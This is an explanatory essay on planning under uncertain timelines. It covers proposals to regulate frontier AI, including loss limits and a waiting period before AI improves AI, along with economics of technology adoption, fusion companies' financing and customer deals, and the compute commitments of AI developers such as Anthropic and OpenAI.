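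Loss is a convenient measure because developers already record it. But Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that it does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn to solve problems and write code. A company could therefore stay within a limit on loss while its models became much more capable. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, thinks limits would need other safeguards to make up for such weaknesses.

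### Can a law act within the warning time?

Legislation usually takes longer than the warning that AI indicators are likely to give. In California, almost two years passed between the introduction of SB 1047, which was vetoed, and the date SB 53 took effect. At the rate METR measured up to 2025, the length of tasks AI can complete grows about tenfold in that time. The EU's duties for high-risk AI will start more than six and a half years after the Commission proposed them, if the date does not move again. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) quotes Amodei describing the machinery of policy as "slow and rickety".

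A legislature can avoid most of this delay by passing the law before the event and letting an agency activate it. Legislators would debate the powers, their limits and the right of appeal while there was still time. The agency would then only have to establish that the event had happened. Such powers are open to misuse, so they should expire unless the agency renews them and publishes its reasons.

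The law should also require reviews at fixed intervals, because an event that never happens or goes unreported cannot trigger one. Sarma and colleagues think annual assessments would be too slow if transformative AI arrived in the late 2020s, so Xavier's quarterly cycle is more suitable for the fastest-moving indicators. Dates are also better for scheduling preparation. An agency should have to hire its testers by a certain month, whatever the models can do by then, but expensive restrictions should be imposed only once there is evidence for them.

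### A waiting period before AI improves AI

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposes a law that would create warning time instead of relying on indicators to provide it. Amodei worries about recursive self-improvement, in which each AI model helps to build a better one. After training a significantly more capable model, a company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve future models. A qualified agency could make the wait substantially longer.

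The waiting period is one of five principles. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, summarises the other four. Companies would assess the risks whenever they began training a leading model or using one internally, and would give outside evaluators the same access as employees. Government or licensed testers could block a release or further training. Companies would also have to halt at certain capability thresholds if their safety work had not kept up. This requirement would turn voluntary if-then commitments into law.

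The waiting period starts when a company finishes a model, so nobody has to forecast a date for it to work. If faster progress brings new models more often, the waits also become more frequent. The rule mainly requires a test of what counts as "significantly more capable". The company could keep using its older models for research during the wait, so the wait would usually delay the next model by less than its full length.

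Anthropic will wait only 14 days, rather than the proposed 60 to 90, and has postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). The article, a Reuters report, describes the gap between the two waits as a sign of pressure from investors and competitors. METR's investigation lasted 77 days, so a similar one would fit into a 90-day wait, but 14 days would allow only the kind of quick tests that outside evaluators already complain about.

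Critics object to the proposal for opposite reasons. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) calculates that if AI that nobody can stop is six model generations away, waiting 14 days for each generation would gain only 84 days. On the same assumptions, the proposed law would gain 12 to 18 months. Häggström thinks a company that believes it might destroy the world should stop whether or not its rivals do. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

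Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, written after Amodei's September essay, accepts that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous but asks why the head of the company winning the race should design the rules. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, describes a chilly reception outside Anthropic.

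The suspicion is reasonable, since a waiting period might benefit a company that is already ahead. But it would also delay that company's newest model, and legislators can judge the rule without trusting the person who proposed it. They should be most careful about who defines the threshold and who can extend the wait. An independent agency would need to make both decisions, so it would need staff who can test models.

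### How governments are planning

Some governments use scenarios so that officials do not have to agree on a forecast. In a 2026 paper, the OECD described futures up to 2030 in which AI progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. Xavier reports that the OECD gave them no probabilities and found too little evidence to rule any of them out. *AI 2030 Scenarios*, a report by the British Government Office for Science, describes five scenarios, including one in which AI disappoints, one in which it disrupts the workforce and one in which a highly capable system behaves unpredictably.

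Scenario exercises can reveal that a plan works in only one future, but they have little effect if no decision depends on them. Sarma and colleagues say policymakers have often neglected forecasts for this reason, and suggest asking conditional questions, such as how a scenario would change if the government restricted exports or paid for more testing. The OECD's scenarios would be more useful to a ministry that had to show what it would do differently in each of its AI programmes if progress stalled or accelerated.

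In the United States, the National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026 required the Secretary of Defense to set up an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee by 1 April 2026. The committee is meant to study the likely course of advanced AI, including AGI, and propose how the department should adopt and control systems more capable than today's. Congress asked for a report by 31 January 2027, and the committee expires at the end of that year. It has no authority over companies, and it will close before many of the dates that forecasters consider likely for AGI.

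Britain is putting international agreement first. On 30 November 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham warned that AI might soon reach a tipping point where it improves itself without human direction. Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use, according to the Prime Minister's Office in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). Burnham will also chair a new Cabinet committee on AI.

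A parliamentary committee had called for a British AI bill in September, but Burnham indicated that the principles should come first, as Business Quarter reports in *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). A good argument for this order is that a developer can move its work out of a country that regulates alone. But if G20 members agree on principles in 2027 and Parliament begins a bill only then, the law may not take effect until 2028 or later. If the tipping point is as close as Burnham fears, Britain needs domestic powers to inspect and test AI systems before the compact is finished.

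## How should firms invest when the date is unknown?

Firms face the same uncertain dates as governments, but a firm that guesses wrong can go bankrupt. A company that only buys technology can often wait for a better version, but companies that develop fusion or AI have to spend heavily before they know when customers will pay.

### Why buyers wait

In 1949 engineers developed the basic oxygen furnace, a breakthrough in steelmaking. No major American producer adopted it until 1964, and in 1968 it made up only 12.2 per cent of the country's steelmaking capacity. By 1980 the share was 80 per cent, which suggests that the furnace was profitable for most producers. In *The Timing of New Technology Adoption*, Hoppe (2002) surveys economists' explanations for such delays.

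In "On technological expectations" (1976, reprinted in a 1983 book), the economist Nathan Rosenberg suggested that firms that look irrationally slow to adopt new technology may be expecting a better version soon. If they buy now, they could own an outdated machine in two years, while rivals that waited own the new one.

Suppose a factory can buy a machine for $60,000 that saves $20,000 a year. A better machine is coming that will cost $100,000 and save $40,000 a year. The table shows the factory's total gain over 15 years, in thousands of dollars, ignoring interest.

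| Better machine arrives in | Buy now and upgrade later | Buy now and keep it | Wait for the better machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 2 | 400 | 240 | 420 |
| Year 5 | 340 | 240 | 300 |
| Year 8 | 280 | 240 | 180 |

If the better machine arrives in year 2, the factory should skip today's model, because two years of savings don't cover its price. If it arrives after more than three years, the factory should buy today's machine and upgrade later. But a firm that can manage only one change, perhaps because it can't afford to retrain its staff twice, should wait for the better machine if it will arrive within six and a half years, even though today's would save five times its price over the 15 years.

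Economists have found the same pattern in more general models. Farzin and colleagues showed in 1998 that a firm that can adopt only once should wait for a better technology than an ordinary profit calculation would require. In 1984, Balcer and Lippman found that merely announcing a discovery can delay purchases of existing technology. AI companies that say AGI is two years away may therefore be giving some customers a reason not to rebuild their business around today's systems.

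There is some evidence that firms behave this way. Weiss (1994), in *The Effects of Expectations on Technology Adoption*, found support for Rosenberg's argument. According to Hoppe, the data came from circuit board makers deciding whether to adopt a new way of mounting components. Uncertainty about how fast the technology would improve discouraged them from adopting the version then on sale.

### When is waiting a mistake?

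A firm has little reason to wait when it can easily reverse a purchase. The factory has reason to wait because it can't get its 60 back, but an office that rents software by the month can switch as soon as something better appears.

A firm can also wait too long for evidence. In Richard Jensen's 1982 model, a firm watches for signs that a technology works and adopts it once it is confident enough. Suppose trials succeed 80 per cent of the time if the technology is good and 40 per cent if it is poor. A firm that starts with even odds and sees two successes and one failure should think the technology is 57 per cent likely to be good. If all three trials succeed, its estimate should be 89 per cent. A firm that needs to be 80 per cent sure should wait in the first case and adopt in the second.

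If every firm prefers to learn from other firms' trials of a new technology, they may all wait, and in a model by Mariotti there is some chance that nobody ever adopts it. Hoppe's model adds competition to this problem. Firms race to adopt first if the technology will probably succeed, but hold back and let another firm take the risk if success is less likely.

A firm that delays adopting a new technology may lose customers to competitors that adopt it earlier. One study of American newspapers in the 1960s found that a newspaper was less likely to buy the new offset presses if its only local competitor had closed, which suggests that rivalry had been speeding up adoption. But a study of British firms that bought computer-controlled machine tools found little sign of this effect.

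Being first is also risky for companies that sell a new product. Golder and Tellis studied 50 markets and found that almost half of the pioneers failed and that later entrants did better on average. Earlier studies overstated pioneers' success because they left out the ones that had disappeared. The pioneers' failure rate should concern fusion and AI developers more than their customers.

### Paying for a long wait

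Fusion developers can't wait for a better product, because they are trying to make it. They have to stay in business until it works. Suppose a company has a 10 per cent chance of success each year for as long as it can pay its staff. Its chance of succeeding is 41 per cent if its money lasts five years and 65 per cent if it lasts ten.

Fusion companies raised a record $4.48 billion in the year to July 2026, bringing private investment since 2021 to $14.24 billion, according to Tracey (2026), in *Nuclear fusion industry attracts record annual funding of $4.48bn*. Figures from PitchBook, a financial data firm, differ but also show funding rising. TechSpot's *Fusion startups keep promising power plants, the physics still says otherwise* (2026) reports PitchBook's count as $3.8 billion in the first eight months of 2026, up from $3.3 billion in all of 2025.

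The money could dry up if the companies miss their dates, so some of them are looking for other income.

Fusion companies can sell by-products of their work before they can sell power. Some customers want neutrons whether or not the machine that makes them produces net energy. SHINE Technologies, in Wisconsin, built its business plan around these customers. It sells medical isotopes and neutron imaging, which can reveal flaws inside industrial parts, and hopes to work up to fusion power. TAE Technologies, which is developing a reactor in California, set up a separate company to treat cancer with neutron beams. It also built a battery and electric vehicle business on the equipment that controls power in its experiments.

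Commonwealth Fusion Systems sells magnets and magnet technology to other fusion developers, such as Realta Fusion. Helion plans to produce helium-3, a very scarce gas, on a commercial scale with its Polaris prototype, according to NEI Magazine. Helion is also seeking up to $175 million from the federal government for work on semiconductors and power modules. Helion would add $50 million of private money and give the government a minority stake, according to EconoTimes' *Helion Seeks Up to $175 Million in Federal Chip Funding*.

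By-products are most useful if they don't depend on the same breakthrough as the power plant. Neutron imaging doesn't, but helium-3 from Polaris depends on the company's fusion machine working well. A side business may also take up engineers' time, and its profits may be too small to pay for a reactor.

Investors can also use **staged finance**, promising money in instalments and paying each one only when the company reaches a milestone, much as the US government does in its fusion programme. If a project has four stages, each costing $250 million with a 60 per cent chance of success, investors who pay for everything at the start spend $1 billion. Investors who stop at the first failure spend about $544 million on average, for the same chance of a working plant.

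Helion announced in 2021 that investors had provided $500 million and would add $1.7 billion if it reached certain milestones. By September 2026 it had raised only about $1.5 billion in total. Its main rounds in 2021, 2025 and June 2026 account for $1.39 billion, so it can have received very little of the $1.7 billion outside those rounds. Tying the money to milestones protected the investors, but Helion still had to find money elsewhere. *Helion funding round grows to $500M* (Stiffler, 2026) reports that the company added $35 million to the June round in September, bringing the round to $500 million.

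A company can also sell electricity from a plant it has not yet built. This brings in little or no money before the plant is running, but a well-known customer can help persuade investors that there is a market.

### Helion and Microsoft

Helion signed the first such agreement in 2023. It promised to supply Microsoft with fusion electricity by 2028 from a plant called Orion, which it is now building in Washington State. Constellation Energy will handle the sale. Helion said Orion would produce at least 50 megawatts after an initial period. The agreement includes penalties for missing the date, according to ImpactAlpha's *Helion Energy snags $425 million to commercialize fusion energy by 2028*, but the companies have not published the size of the penalties or the price of the power.

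Helion's dates have since become vaguer. When it started building Orion in July 2025, it still said the plant would provide electricity to Microsoft in 2028, as S&P Global's *Helion Energy breaks ground on fusion power plant* (2025) reported. In 2026 it removed that prediction from its website, where it now says only that Orion will "begin initial operations in 2028". Jackie Siebens, Helion's director of public affairs, told a conference that Orion would "in no universe" reach its full 50 megawatts in 2028. Neuhauser reports that full power will not come before 2029 or 2030.

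Siebens said the contract requires Orion to "be connected to the grid and begin operations by the end of 2028". It is unclear whether Orion has to supply any electricity by then. If it doesn't, Helion could avoid the penalties with a plant that produces nothing useful, and the contract would be weak evidence of when fusion power will arrive.

The target for Polaris has changed too. In 2021 Helion said it would demonstrate net electricity by 2024. It missed that date, according to *Nuclear fusion is the tech that could power AI* (Becker, 2025), and now aims only to demonstrate "electricity from fusion", which could be less than the machine consumes. In February 2026 Helion announced a record plasma temperature of 150 million degrees Celsius (Fortune, 2026). But two plasma physicists questioned in papers this year whether its approach can work. Helion replies that its design recovers energy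 much more efficiently than they assume.

Helion and its investors bear most of the cost of delay, because they have to pay for extra years of development and any penalties. Microsoft would have to buy the missing electricity elsewhere, but 50 megawatts for a full year is only about 0.44 terawatt-hours, or 0.25 per cent of what American data centres used in 2023.

The agreement is also too small to pay for Helion's research. At a generous $100 per megawatt-hour, Orion would earn at most $44 million a year from 50 megawatts, about 3 per cent of what Helion has raised. The steelmaker Nucor has agreed to a 500-megawatt project, but that is a development deal for a later plant.

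### Commonwealth's customers

Commonwealth Fusion Systems has chosen a later date and signed up larger customers. In 2025 it announced that Google would buy 200 megawatts from ARC, its planned 400-megawatt plant in Virginia, and that the Italian energy company Eni would buy power worth more than $1 billion. The companies have not published prices or penalties, so outsiders can't tell how they would share the cost of a delay. Google and Eni are also shareholders in Commonwealth, so a delay would hurt them as investors as well as customers.

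In September 2026 Commonwealth's chief executive, Bob Mumgaard, told a G20 meeting that the company was preparing to start building in Virginia and could have fusion power on the grid in the early 2030s. He warned against "the fallacy that the past is prologue" and said the company had raised about $4 billion, according to IANS's *Fusion power could reach US grid by 2030s* (2026). That sum is more than a quarter of all private money in fusion. Commonwealth expects to test SPARC before it finishes ARC, so Google and Eni should learn whether the physics works before they need the power.

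### What sceptical scientists expect

Many fusion scientists think the companies' dates are too early. Alain Bécoulet, ITER's chief scientist, says connecting a fusion plant to the grid "will never happen" within five to ten years, according to nuclear-news' *Nuclear fusion's moment of truth* (2026), an extract from a Financial Times report. He expects experiments to produce substantial fusion power within a decade, but in bursts of perhaps 20 seconds at most, which no power company would buy.

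Steven Cowley, who directs the Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory, is more optimistic about a first plant. TechSpot reports that he is "confident" that a pilot plant could produce net electricity by the late 2030s. He expects early plants to need about ten years of testing, so a commercial reactor would come around mid-century.

Alberto Loarte, who heads ITER's science division, told Becker that fusion experiments have always taken 10 to 15 years after starting up to approach their best performance. The companies' schedules do not include this period. If SPARC started in 2027 and needed even ten years, Commonwealth would be building ARC without knowing how well the design could perform.

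Bécoulet and Loarte are not neutral, because they work for a project that the companies hope to overtake. The companies have a stronger incentive to be too optimistic, because it is hard to raise money without a clear route to revenue. Brandon Sorbom, Commonwealth's chief science officer, points to how quickly his team built its first magnet prototype, and sees no reason in physics why commercial fusion should take more than ten years. But a magnet is one part of a plant, and nobody has yet built a full-scale blanket to capture the heat and make new fuel.

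Investors can ask what would happen to the company if Cowley is right, without having to settle the disagreement. A developer that promises power in 2032 but cannot deliver it until 2050 needs money for another 18 years. Staged payments limit its investors' losses, but only new investors or another source of income could keep the company going.

### Ordering computers before the customers come

AI developers must order computing capacity long before they know how much they will sell. Dario Amodei told Dwarkesh Patel in February 2026 that it takes a year or two to build or reserve a data centre. He guessed that AI with the intellect of Nobel Prize winners was one to three years away, but he was less sure how soon revenue would follow. He said it might take another one or two years, or possibly five. A developer could therefore be right about when the capability arrives and still go bankrupt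 because customers adopt it slowly.

Amodei used round numbers to illustrate the risk of buying too much computing. Anthropic's revenue was running at about $10 billion a year at the start of 2026 and had been growing tenfold every year. At that pace it would reach $1 trillion by the end of 2027. If the company ordered $1 trillion of computing a year on that forecast and revenue came to only $800 billion, no hedge "could stop me from going bankrupt", he said. He added that a firm buying on that scale would destroy itself if its forecast were off by only a year. Growth of five times a year instead of ten would leave revenue at $250 billion.

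### One year early or one year late

Amodei also gave a simple example of an AI company that spends $100 billion a year on computing, half to train new models and half to serve customers. Serving customers brings in $150 billion a year, so the company makes a profit of $50 billion.

Suppose this company is now a fifth of that size. It spends $20 billion on computing and earns $30 billion. Demand will grow fivefold either next year or the year after, and the company has to place its order now. The table shows next year's profit or loss in billions of dollars.

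| Computing ordered for next year | Demand grows next year | Demand grows a year later |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | +50 | −70 |
| 60 | +30 | −30 |
| 20 | +10 | +10 |

If the company orders 100 and demand comes late, it has bought capacity a year too early and loses 70. A small order would have made 10, so the mistake costs 80. If it orders 20 and demand comes next year, it has bought capacity a year too late and makes 10 instead of 50, so that mistake costs 40. The large order is therefore the better bet only if the chance that demand comes next year is above two in three.

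Reserves matter as much as the odds. If the company has $50 billion in reserves, it can survive losing $30 billion on a medium order but not $70 billion on a large one. With the large order, it would go bankrupt just before the good years began unless someone lent it the difference. Amodei described a similar compromise at Anthropic, which had bought enough computing to benefit from strong growth but not enough for another year of tenfold growth.

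Buying late can also cost more than the table shows. A developer that runs short has to limit customers' usage, turn new ones away or pay more for scarce capacity elsewhere, according to Morningstar's *Anthropic's IPO will be huge—and risky*. If the customers it turns away go to rivals for good, and their business is worth another 40, the large order becomes worthwhile once the chance of early growth is above one in two. A developer that buys too early can still use the idle computers to train better models.

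### The bets that Anthropic and OpenAI have made

Anthropic disclosed the size of its investment commitments when it filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for selling its shares, on 26 October. It has committed to buy at least $475 billion of cloud computing, or as much as $750 billion including leases on chips, according to *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026). It must pay much of this even if its customers use little. Its revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.28 billion. At that rate, $475 billion equals more than 14 years of revenue.

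In June 2026 Anthropic had about $10.8 billion of contracted revenue still to come, roughly 2 per cent of its cloud commitments. About 80 per cent of its revenue came from businesses that pay for what they use, and many contracts let them cut back or leave with little or no notice.

In its prospectus, Anthropic warns investors that it "must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly" to pay these bills, that it expects growth to slow, and that it may have to cut prices.

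The company also has several kinds of protection:

- It had $131 billion on hand and took in $3.9 billion more cash than it spent in the first half of the year, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*.
- It can leave some contracts. Willison (2026) quotes a SpaceX filing from May in which Anthropic agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month for computing until May 2029, but either side could end the deal with 90 days' notice.
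- Other companies carry part of the risk. The research group Epoch AI explains that outside investors pay for equipment in advance and Anthropic repays them over time. Google and Broadcom, which have longer financial records, reassure those investors with commitments of their own.

The SpaceX terms reduce one risk but add the risk that SpaceX takes the computers back just when Anthropic needs them. Google and Broadcom's support means more companies would share the loss if demand came late, but it does not make the overall bet safer.

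Anthropic's sales easily covered the cost of serving its customers in the first half of 2026, when it spent $2.4 billion on computing to serve them and $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure for research. The company is gambling on how fast those sales will grow. A company with such large fixed bills also has a financial reason to resist anything that delays its next model, including the waiting period Amodei has proposed.

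Growth can pause quickly, as it did at OpenAI. Fortune, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported in December that the company's annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November 2026, roughly the same as two months earlier. OpenAI says it is "rapidly growing". The Next Web reported in November that OpenAI's third-quarter revenue was $10 billion, almost three times as much as a year before, but that the company had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion.

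OpenAI's operating loss also exceeded its revenue in 2025, at $20.92 billion against $13.07 billion, according to press reports cited in Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. The loss has since shrunk relative to revenue, although the 2026 loss figure is adjusted and may leave out some costs.

Two flat months do not prove a lasting slowdown, but they would leave a company that had planned for revenue to triple every year about 17 per cent below its plan. That is close to the 20 per cent shortfall in Amodei's example, in which a company goes bankrupt after betting everything on one growth rate. OpenAI may not have made such a bet, but if it has, a short pause would be enough to cause serious trouble.

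### Firms that only use AI

A bank or manufacturer that uses AI is in a much safer position than the AI developers, who have taken on most of the risk of buying too early. It can keep that advantage by choosing short contracts.

Anthropic now offers businesses lower prices if they sign for several years and promise a minimum amount of spending. Suppose a firm pays 100 a year without a commitment, or 80 a year if it signs for three years. The commitment saves 60 in total if nothing changes. But if a rival offers an equally good service for 50 a year after the first year, an uncommitted firm can switch and pay 200 in total, while a committed firm pays 240. The commitment is therefore cheaper on average only if the chance of such an offer is below 60 per cent. A firm that expects AI to improve quickly should probably pay extra to stay flexible, or commit only to the amount it is sure to use.

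Well-organised data should also keep its value. If advanced AI arrives late, a firm can still use accurate records with ordinary software. If the firm also has a collection of past tasks with known correct answers, it can test each new model as soon as it comes out. These tests are useful because impressions are unreliable, as METR's trial with programmers showed, but that finding doesn't establish how much a firm should spend on organising its data.

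An older study by Weiss found that circuit board makers with more skill and knowledge were less likely to adopt new technology early. This fits a model in which firms that are good at judging a technology gain more by waiting, because they learn more in the meantime. So firms that train staff to evaluate AI need not buy more of it right away. The study does not show that the skilled firms earned higher profits.

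Some training becomes outdated when the product does. In Chari and Hopenhayn's model, which Hoppe describes, each technology needs its own skills, which slows the spread of the next one. An accountant who has learned the quirks of one AI system may have to start again with its successor, but if she knows how to spot a false entry, she can check the work of either. That skill would lose much of its value only if AI became so reliable that nobody needed to check its work.

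The steel and electricity cases suggest that firms should start some of this work before the technology is finished. Factories took decades after adopting electric power to get its full benefit. A firm that tries AI on a few tasks now can find out which jobs it would have to reorganise, at little cost if progress stalls. Such trials will not protect a translation agency if its customers can get equally good translations directly from an AI system. Its owners may do better to avoid long leases and large debts, so they can shrink or change the business when they have to.
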